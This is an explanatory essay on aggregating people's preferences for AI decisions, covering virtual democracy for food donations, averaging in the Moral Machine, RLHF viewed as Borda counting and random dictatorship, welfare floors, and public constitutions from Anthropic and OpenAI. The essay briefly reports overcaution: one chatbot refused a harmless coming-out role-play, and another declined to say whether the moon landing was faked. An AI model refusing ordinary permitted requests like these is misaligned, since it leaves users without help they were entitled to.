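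As in Pittsburgh, Noothigattu and colleagues began by fitting a list of weights to each person. But a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so they averaged all the lists into one. The car would score its options with the averaged weights and choose the one with the highest score. The choice of voting rule then hardly matters, because they proved that the option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first, under Borda and any other rule that meets some mild conditions.

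To see how much the averaging loses, they compared its choices with a Borda count over a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The averaging is therefore close to the longer calculation, but nobody knows whether either matches what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. Each person had made only about 14 choices. In a separate test with simulated voters, the method found the right winner 84% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92% of the time with 100.

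A food charity has a few dozen voters and can wait several seconds for an answer, so the Pittsburgh team kept each voter's model separate and counted the models' rankings for each donation. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "virtual democracy" for the general approach of learning each person's preferences, predicting how that person would rank the options in a new case, and applying a voting rule to the predictions. Because the team didn't average the models, the choice of voting rule matters again.

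### Why Borda tolerates errors in the models

The Pittsburgh models correctly predicted a participant's choice between two organizations about 90% of the time. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result from slightly wrong rankings as from the true ones.

The researchers assumed that small errors are more common than large ones. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more accurate models. Neighbouring options therefore often swap places in the predictions, but a person's first choice seldom falls to the bottom.

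Suppose 100 people rank ten organizations. 52 people put A first and B second, while 48 put B first and A last. Head to head, A beats B by 52 to 48. Now suppose the models wrongly swap A and B for a tenth of the first group, or about five people. They would rarely make this mistake for the second group, who rank A and B far apart. The predicted result is then 53 to 47 for B, so a few small errors have reversed the majority.

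Under the Borda count, which gives nine points for first place, eight for second, and so on down to zero for last, the true rankings give A 468 points and B 848. Each of the five swaps moves only one point from A to B, so the totals become 463 and 853 and the order stays the same.

Kahng and colleagues proved a general version of both results. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. By contrast, every rule that follows majority comparisons whenever they form a consistent ranking has cases with clear majorities where errors will probably change the outcome. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectured that Borda preserves election outcomes under random errors better than any other method in a broad class of fair methods.

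In the example, though, B wins under Borda even with everyone's true rankings, although most people prefer A to B. Tolerating errors means getting the result that Borda would have given with real ballots, which will not reassure someone who thinks A should have won.

The proof also assumes that each model's errors are random and independent of the others'. If many models miss the same preference in the same way, adding voters doesn't cancel the error. For example, many Pittsburgh participants favoured medium-sized organizations over both small and large ones. A formula that multiplies size by a single weight can't express this, since it must favour either the largest or the smallest. The researchers tried formulas that allowed for such preferences, but found them slightly less accurate overall, probably because there were too few answers per person to fit the extra weights.

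### Averaging weights can shut out a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) criticize the averaging step in the self-driving car system. They imagine a population made up of two groups, each unanimous, and ask how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree.

Each group's list of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with all arrows the same length. The wider the angle between two arrows, the more often the groups disagree, and at 90 degrees they disagree in half of all cases. The average points between the two arrows, nearer to the majority's. The fraction of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The minority wins less than its proportional share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more often. For a minority of 30%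 at 90 degrees, the average is about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins about 23/90, or 26%, of disputes. At 150 degrees, where the groups disagree in five cases out of six, it wins about one in eight.

However, winning disputes in proportion to a group's size is a demanding standard. If these people voted directly on each choice between two options, the 70% majority would win every dispute. The minority does better than that under honest averaging.

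The majority can do better by being dishonest. Suppose 70% of people care only about short trips and 30% care only about poverty. The honest average gives short trips a weight of 0.7 and poverty 0.3. But if the majority pretends that it would rather not help poor areas, and reports weights of 0.90 for short trips and −0.43 for poverty, the average weight on poverty becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is almost zero, so the minority's concern has almost no effect. The minority can exaggerate in return, but Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always offset whatever the minority reports. In some cases the two sides never settle on a stable pair of reports, and whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

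The Pittsburgh system avoids this problem because it counts rankings instead of averaging weights. But people can manipulate a Borda count too, as Feffer and colleagues point out. Lee and colleagues reply that manipulators would gain little, since the same model votes on many future donations that nobody can predict. That seems right for any single donation, but it is less convincing for an organization's lasting features. A large pantry in a poor area will still be large and in a poor area next month, so it could gain by exaggerating how much size and local poverty should count. With 3 votes in 100 it wouldn't gain much on its own, and Lee and colleagues say the question needs testing in practice.

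Some rules are strategyproof, such as picking a person at random and letting that person decide, but few people would want to allocate food this way, let alone program cars. Feffer and colleagues also discuss rules based on medians, and argue that any voting rule should be combined with discussion in which disadvantaged groups have a real say.

### People's judgments may not fit a fixed formula

In an early paper, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues raised the possibility of letting models of people's moral values vote. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) later gave reasons for doubt. The researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and asked them to explain their reasoning.

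Half of the people interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture. For example, a person might ignore a patient's age unless it is above 70. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for such decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

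Similarly, one volunteer in Pittsburgh found that she had favoured large organizations in some comparisons and small ones in others, and concluded that size shouldn't matter at all. A staff member gave more weight to travel time when comparing pairs, which reminded her of daily work, and more to poverty and income when writing rules. She decided that the model based on her comparisons was more realistic, but that the one based on her rules also represented her. How researchers ask the question can therefore affect what the model votes for.

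Lee and colleagues have a partial answer. Their participants had time to notice such inconsistencies, revise their rules and retrain their models, whereas those in the kidney study had a single interview and needed no experience of the subject. A model can also predict someone's choices well without reasoning as that person does, and the vote depends only on getting the ranking right. But Keswani and colleagues argue that the reasoning also matters in moral decisions, since people may not trust a decision reached in a way they wouldn't recognize. A model that was accurate when built will also keep voting the same way after its owner changes her mind, unless someone updates it.

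### Whether a model's vote counts as consent

Lee and colleagues connect the legitimacy of government to the consent of the governed, which democracies seek by asking people for input, often through elections. But their system collects people's input once and then votes for them indefinitely. A participant doesn't hear about each donation and can't object to it, and she may never learn that her model helped send food somewhere she would have thought absurd.

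One reply is that people often consent to a procedure without approving each decision. Voters elect representatives, who then vote on laws those voters have never read. The 15 participants who finished the study had inspected their models, seen them applied to examples and picked the one they wanted to use, which looks much like appointing a representative. The comparison is weaker for the eight who left before the session for choosing between models, because their models were still among the 23 that voted in the simulation. It is also limited because voters can replace a representative at the next election. Lee and colleagues say they will explore a system that lets people join or update their models at any time, which would strengthen the comparison.

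Most of the people affected had no model. The eight recipient organizations in the study were a small fraction of the 380 that could receive food. The organizations' clients, who would eat the food, took no part. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them because, the researchers explained, clients usually know little about how the food reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and planned to recruit more widely. Under the old system, dispatchers had not asked any of these people either when allocating food.

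Under the dispatchers, one organization received 59 donations in five months. In the simulation of the models' vote, no organization would have received more than 20, so that one would have lost at least 39 deliveries, or about two-thirds. Losses as concentrated as this brought Boston's parents out to protest. Lee and colleagues' interviews don't cover how organizations like this one would respond.

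## One default chatbot for everyone: pooled ratings and public rules

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question in private get answers from the same model. If its maker trains it to be warmer, or stricter about what it will discuss, the change affects both people, even if one wanted the opposite. In Pittsburgh, 23 people's models voted separately on each donation, whereas a chatbot's maker usually pools people's judgments during training, and every user starts from the result.

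The maker decides how much of that result a user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public document on how its models should behave. That document separates hard rules from defaults. Users can't override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A default applies until a user or developer asks for something else, so a user can generally have ChatGPT roast her if she asks. Some defaults are harder to change than others. A model can infer a user's preferred tone from the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit request.

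Hard rules are therefore outputs shared by all users, while defaults are shared by everyone who hasn't changed them, including people who don't know they can.

### Pooled ratings as a hidden vote

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. Typically, raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, turns the gap between two scores into a prediction:

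probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and if one answer leads by 2 points, the rater has an 88% chance of preferring it. The developer then trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

No step of the process counts votes. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% the other, the formula treats the split as noise around a standard that everyone shares. Halpern and colleagues explain how the scores combine preferences when raters actually want different things. With enough comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks the answers to a question in order of their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This happens because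 the fitting ends when each answer's predicted win rate against random alternatives equals its actual win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

Paraphrases can therefore change the winner. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. With only those two answers, A wins. Then the model adds B′, a slightly clumsier version of B, which everyone ranks just below B. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, 100 raters give A 60 × 2 = 120 points and B 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. B now has the top score, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the result can depend on how many versions of each answer are in the sample.

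Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair to a single majority verdict, which looks like data cleaning, and then fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the example, A beats both B and B′ by 60 to 40, so it still ranks first.

### What a model does for each person

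A ranking of answers doesn't show how well each user fares. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate this with a framework that describes every answer by a list of features, such as warmth and brevity, and every person by a list of weights on those features. Each question offers the model two answers. A single list of numbers, the model's impact, then sums up its behaviour:

impact = average over all questions of (first answer's features − second answer's features) × (probability of choosing the first answer − ½)

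A person's welfare is the inner product of her weights and the model's impact, meaning the sum of each weight times the impact on that trait. Suppose a model's impact is +0.2 on warmth and −0.1 on brevity. Someone with a weight of 3 on warmth and 1 on brevity gets 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who dislikes warmth and wants short answers, with weights of −1 and 2, gets −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. A model that always chose between the two answers by coin toss would give everyone zero, so the second person would be better off with the coin toss.

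Wojtowicz and colleagues can compare very different training methods on the same scale because a model affects welfare only through this one list. Total welfare is highest for the model whose impact has the largest inner product with the average of everyone's weights.

Their main result about RLHF is that pooling the ratings has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws one rater at random and answers as that rater would. The trained model doesn't actually run this lottery, and it may behave differently on a particular question. But the fitting ends when the model's choices match the raters' choices on average for each feature, and those averages determine the model's effect on everyone's welfare. The result assumes that training uses the same mix of questions that users later ask.

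If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and each has the same chance of being drawn for every question, the lottery is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides. This makes it strategyproof, because a rater's answer matters only if she is drawn, and then she does best by answering truthfully.

### Nine people against one

A random dictatorship reflects how many people hold each preference, but not how strongly they hold it. Suppose ten people share a model that must answer "yes" or "no" to some request. Nine of them each gain 1 if it says "yes" instead of "no", and the tenth loses 20. If all ten label without errors, nine labels in ten favour "yes", so the trained model says "yes" 90% of the time. A coin flip would say "yes" 50% of the time, so the model's total welfare relative to a coin flip is 0.4 × (9 − 20) = −4.4. A model that always said "no" would score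 −0.5 × (9 − 20) = +5.5.

| How the model decides | Chance of "yes" | Welfare of each of the nine | Welfare of the tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | +0.5 | −10 | −5.5 |
| Pooled ratings, no errors | 90% | +0.4 | −8 | −4.4 |
| Pooled ratings, with errors | 66% | +0.16 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| Largest total welfare | 0% | −0.5 | +10 | +5.5 |

Pooled ratings do a little better than a majority vote because the tenth person sometimes gets her way. They do better still when raters make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who gains only 1 from "yes" picks it 73% of the time, whereas someone who loses 20 almost never does. People who care less make more mistakes, so the ratings partly reflect how much people care, which helps the tenth person.

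It also gives the nine a reason to exaggerate. If they pretend to be certain and choose "yes" every time, they push the model from 66% back to 90%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in general, when ordinary ratings contain such hesitation, a rater gains by acting more certain than she is. RLHF is strategyproof only in the limit where nobody hesitates, and in that limit the ratings carry no information about strength of feeling.

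A developer who recorded who gave each label and knew how much each person cared could give the tenth person's labels more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that weighting raters individually can reproduce any weighted sum of their preferences. Pooling everyone's labels with equal weights allows at most one result.

### The cost in four sets of real choices

Few real disagreements are as lopsided as nine against one. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare a random dictatorship loses in practice by fitting weights to people's choices in four datasets, including the Pittsburgh food comparisons and the Moral Machine's car dilemmas. For chatbots, they used the Community Alignment dataset, in which more than 3,000 people from five countries compared pairs of answers. They kept the 2,387 raters who had made at least 20 comparisons and described the answers by 15 features.

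The table compares each loss with the average majority margin, the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. A margin of 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split.

| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost compared with the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Which organization gets food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
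| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss from a random dictatorship grows as people split more evenly. It was larger in the food data than for chatbot answers, even though participants in the food data mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how much each should count, while people judging chatbot answers often wanted opposite things. Agreeing that short trips and poor neighbourhoods both matter doesn't help much when people must choose between a nearby pantry and one in a poor neighbourhood.

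Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited, which is fair compared with the nine-against-one case, but losing a quarter of the achievable welfare is a lot for a method that companies use to set defaults for the public. Even maximizing total welfare left some of the 2,387 raters below zero, meaning worse off than with a coin toss, as did following pooled ratings and imitating a random dictatorship.

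### Welfare floors

A developer can rule out such harm by setting a floor, a minimum level of welfare that the model must give every person, and then maximizing total welfare subject to that floor. Mathematically, this is the same as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than with a coin toss. The highest floor that everyone can reach at once gives maximin.

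In the nine-against-one example, a floor of zero on each person's welfare forces the model to say "yes" exactly half the time. Any more would put the tenth person below zero, and any less would put the nine below it. Total welfare drops from 5.5 to 0. A looser floor of −0.25 lets the model reduce this to 25% of the time, for a total of 2.75. The floor protects the majority in this example because maximising total welfare would favour the tenth person. With many questions, the loss in total welfare is usually smaller, since a model can make up for a person's loss on one question with a gain on another.

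Among the 2,387 raters, the floors worked as intended, and average welfare fell as the floor rose. Nearly all of that loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. When Wojtowicz and colleagues removed one of them from the data, everyone else's welfare rose. This doesn't in itself justify leaving such people out, since the floor exists to protect them. Whether protecting them is worth the loss in average welfare is the question that divided the defenders of timetables X and Z.

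### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures assume linear utility, where a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Half of the people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews used thresholds, which don't fit this form unless someone adds them as features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding the square of each feature. The richer formula predicted choices better on both of their measures only in the kidney data, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. If the richer formula were correct, a model built on the simpler one would lose at most 4% of welfare in any of the four datasets. So the conclusions don't depend on leaving out the squares, though people's preferences could depart from a weighted sum in other ways.

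Comparing people is a bigger difficulty. The fitted weights are larger for someone who chooses consistently than for someone who wavers, so a hesitant rater counts for less in the total even if she cares just as much. Also, if the 15 features omit something that a group of raters cares about, the calculation leaves out their loss, so a welfare floor can't protect them from it.

### How bad pooled ratings can get

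In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 4 means that users could get as little as a quarter of the best achievable average.

Their bounds depend on a number β, which is higher when raters more reliably pick the answer they prefer. For large β, no method that learns only from pairwise comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It skips the scores and looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against any rival model's. RLHF's distortion is at least about β, even if the developer doesn't restrict how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. If the developer keeps it close, as is usual, the distortion can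 grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs of answers the raters compared.

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because, when people never hesitate, a comparison shows which answer they prefer but not how strongly. This is the same problem that hurt the tenth person above. The guarantee is also designed to cover worst cases, which are rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, but they found no such case in their four datasets.

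### What people ask for in their own words

A comparison also leaves out the reason for a choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers to the question of how an AI model should always behave. The answers come from the PRISM dataset, collected from crowdworkers in late 2023 (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026).

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness or caring (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%). Someone who writes three sentences about accuracy may take politeness for granted, so the lower figures don't show that people disagree. The percentages are also approximate, because two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

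The better evidence of conflict is that some people asked for opposite things. About 15% mentioned how human a model should seem. Of these, 57% wanted it more human, 33% less, and the rest were torn. One person wanted to feel as if they were talking to a real person, while others found this creepy or wanted the model to be less personal. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss, came up in 11% of answers, with 65% of those in favour and 23% against. One opponent said a model had refused to role-play a conversation in which the user came out to a transphobic parent.

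People even meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were censoring. They would all agree with a rule that was only "be truthful", but they would disagree about how the model should follow it when answering a question about vaccines. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda.

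Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Twice, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The models were from 2023, so the error rate is weak evidence about current ones, and two cases are too few to show how often users make such choices. But they illustrate how pooled ratings could train a model to be less accurate, even though accuracy is what people most often say they want, because raters can reward only the accuracy they notice.

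Personalization could settle much of the disagreement about warmth. Many respondents wrote conditions such as "unless otherwise asked", which a default that users can turn off would satisfy. Guardrails are harder to personalize, because some of the people they protect are not in the conversation. A respondent who wrote "Don't help terrorists", for example, was asking for a rule that applies to other users too.

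Limits of this kind determine which answers a model may give at all, even on request. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for setting them. The simplest rule permits every option that at least a fixed share of people approve. But an approval count can't distinguish mild dislike scattered among many people from an objection shared by one group. Dong and colleagues therefore consider giving groups a veto power that grows with their size. A group with 30% of the people can block an option if none of them approves of it and all of them prefer more than 70% of the other options to it.

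This protects a minority when the majority would permit something that harms them. Applied to a chatbot, it would also let 30% of the public forbid answers that the other 70% wanted to read in private. Whether that is protection or interference depends on whether the answers affect anyone besides the person who asked, which approval counts and rankings don't show.

### Anthropic's public constitution, 2023

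Written rules at least let people read and dispute the choices. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write some. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles from the public.

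The 1,002 participants were representative of American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. On Polis, an online voting platform, participants voted on one another's statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training method couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

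To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups by their votes. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. This is the Nash product with agreement rates in place of utilities. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement supported by 90% of the first group and 30% of the second has 70% support overall, and so does a statement supported by 70% of each group. But the first statement scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, while the second statement scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

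*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a study of the parallels between AI alignment and legal interpretation, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The lowest score in the constitution was about 0.72, and since neither share can exceed 1, every statement needed the support of at least about 72% of each group, far more than a simple majority. But this protects only the two groups that the software found. A small community that voted differently from everyone else, and whose members were scattered across both groups, could lose on every statement.

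Participants mostly agreed with each other. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. About half the ideas in their constitution were also in the one Anthropic was already using for its Claude models. Their constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

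Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in rating points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, in rating points | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The models were equally capable, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's rules on harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The model with the public's rules relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias, including disability, age and race. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

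On political questions, however, its answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take a side, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. People who want an impartial chatbot don't necessarily want one that shares their opinions, so resemblance is a poor measure of whether the rules worked.

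None of these tests directly measured how well the model followed its constitution. The participants also voted on each principle separately and never decided which should take priority when two conflicted. It is easy to agree that an AI should be both honest and kind, but the two may conflict when someone asks whether their novel is any good. Huang and colleagues left such choices to the model and say that these choices need much more human input. Some of the consensus may exist only because participants didn't have to make them.

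### OpenAI's survey, 2025

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general principles. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies of this idea with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the results of a larger effort to compare the Model Spec with public opinion.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

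The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a different number. GPT-5 Thinking had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. An average of 80% is also possible even if a minority disagreed with the document on nearly everything they saw.

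OpenAI used the disagreements to develop proposals for changing the text. In one approach, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, drafted a change, and tested whether the new wording brought the automated rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated approach missed, for instance by inferring that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

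The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidance on political content, deferred a proposal to allow erotica for adults, and rejected one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI was cautious about political content because the survey had asked each person about single answers. Someone might reasonably see no harm in one tailored political message, but a chatbot that wrote millions of them could manipulate people on a large scale. This is a serious argument, because the survey gave participants no way to consider effects that appear only when many people use the same model. But it doesn't tell us whether participants would have changed their minds after hearing the objection. OpenAI could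 have explained the risk to them and asked again.

### Who kept the final say

In both projects, the company's staff or their research partners turned the public's answers into rules. Huang and colleagues counted 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then built the public one by taking the highest-scoring statements until they reached the same number. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. They reworded the remaining statements as instructions, with several people checking one another's work, and published the votes so that outsiders could repeat the analysis. Participants had no say in the cut-off, and a lower one would have admitted more divisive statements.

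OpenAI's reviewers had more discretion, since they could reject a change that most participants wanted. The company says it is less likely to adopt proposals that affect rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. Public input therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't change. There is a case for this, because the highest rules guard against the gravest harms and a survey of 1,000 people is a weak basis for loosening them. But users who disagree with those rules have no remedy besides public input.

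In March 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as something it was investing in. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response. The public's role is thus more like that of the Boston parents who filled in a survey about school start times than that of the Pittsburgh participants, who decided how many votes each group would have.

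Neither project provides much evidence on whether people accept the result. Anthropic's raters came from a different platform and judged the finished model's answers, not how the public had chosen its rules. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they meant. It also warns that people may not see the process as legitimate enough, because its many automated steps are hard to interpret.

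## One recommendation for a group: which rule counts as a compromise

Two friends who ask an app where to have dinner need one answer, even if they want different things. A program that makes one recommendation for several people is called a group recommender. It usually starts with each person's rating of each option and applies a rule to choose one. Masthoff's *Group modeling* describes ten rules that a television could use to choose what to show people watching together.

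Two of the rules for choosing one recommendation for a group are standard. Additive recommendation adds up people's ratings, as the utilitarian rule adds up their utilities, and picks the option with the highest total. Least misery is maximin, which picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example with two people and five options where the two rules disagree. The last row of the table adds the Nash product.

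| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |
| Product | 0 | 8 | 9 | **16** | 4 |

Adding picks C, which the second person loves and the first can hardly stand. Least misery picks D, which both find tolerable.

Designers have used both rules. PolyLens, a film recommender, used least misery on the theory that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. Intrigue, which suggested sights to tourists, used a weighted sum that counted children and disabled people more heavily. Masthoff points out that someone with unusual tastes may lose every time under the sum, while under least misery one person who dislikes a film can keep everyone else from ever seeing it.

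People who judge the results don't clearly prefer either rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, showed 284 people restaurant ratings by invented groups of five and the restaurant one rule had picked. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average fairness score was 0.51 for adding and 0.48 for least misery. A rule that lets members choose in turn scored 0.61, but the differences between rules were not statistically significant overall. The group's make-up mattered much more, and how well a rule did depended on whether the group was united, had one outlier or was split into two camps.

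Average scores like these can hide a strong preference for one rule, because different rules often pick the same restaurant. To find out which rule people favour, researchers have to show them cases where the rules pick different restaurants.

### Three proposals from a health department

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, did this for the sum and the Nash product. Participants read that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. Every proposal gave each group some benefit, which was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or more years of life, depending on the version. Participants then chose the "best compromise".

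In one case, the first proposal cut the average cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while the second cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal came last under both rules.

Hand-picked cases can favour one side, so the researchers generated all 19,657 distinct combinations of three proposals in which each group gains 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in 162 of them, or 0.8%. The researchers drew 18 of these 162 at random and added 16 cases where the rules agreed to check that people understood the task. Three people answered each disagreement case in each of the four versions, for a total of 18 × 4 × 3 = 216 answers.

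They repeated this with four sets of 102 participants, who saw different charts. One chart drew each proposal as bars whose total area equals the sum. The other drew it as a box whose volume equals the product. The last column of the table covers 11 of the 16 agreement cases, leaving out five with ties.

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option | Chose the shared winner when the rules agreed |
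|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |

Someone guessing would pick each option a third of the time. People chose the Nash product's option far more often than that in every row, and the sum's option far less often. The charts don't seem to have steered people towards the rule they depicted, because the area chart, which shows the sum, produced the most answers in line with the product. The charts did help people follow the numbers, since without one, fewer than half of the answers picked the option that both rules favoured.

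Moore and colleagues also ran a version with gains drawn at random from 1 to 101. The rules disagreed in 17% of the generated cases. Participants saw no charts and again favoured the Nash product.

### Other rules that fit the answers

Moore and colleagues don't suppose that their participants multiplied three numbers in their heads, which few people do. A simpler motive, such as not wanting to leave a group with almost nothing, might lead to the same choices. Because the only possible gains were 1, 51 and 101, the proposal with the larger sum has the smaller product in only one case, when it gives two groups 101 and the third group 1 while the other proposal gives every group 51. A person who likes equal shares would also choose the even proposal.

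The researchers also compared the Nash product with maximin, and again found a strong preference for the Nash product where the two disagreed. The cases with three fixed amounts can't test this cleanly. Any proposal that leaves a group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while any that leaves no group with 1 has a product of at least 132,651, so whenever maximin has a single winner, the Nash product picks the same one. The better evidence against maximin comes from the cases with random amounts. That evidence also fits earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which people preferred raising the total to raising the lowest share.

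A third rival keeps the sum but subtracts a penalty for inequality:

score = (1 − α) × average gain − α × average gap between two groups

The number α sets the size of the penalty, from 0, which gives the plain sum, to 1, which ignores the total. With α at 0.3, the lopsided proposal scores 0.7 × 67.7 − 0.3 × 66.7 = 27.4, and the even one scores 0.7 × 51 − 0 = 35.7. Moore and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1. Wherever this rule and the Nash product selected different proposals, participants preferred the Nash product's choice. But at 0.2 and 0.3 the two rules always selected the same proposal, so the answers can't be used to compare them at those values.

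The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against the plain sum than for the Nash product in particular. The researchers read it as support for contractualism, the view that a fair arrangement is one everybody could agree to, because the Nash product began as a model of bargaining. But someone who adds up gains and moderately dislikes inequality would have given the same answers without thinking about agreement.

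### Dollars and days are not utilities

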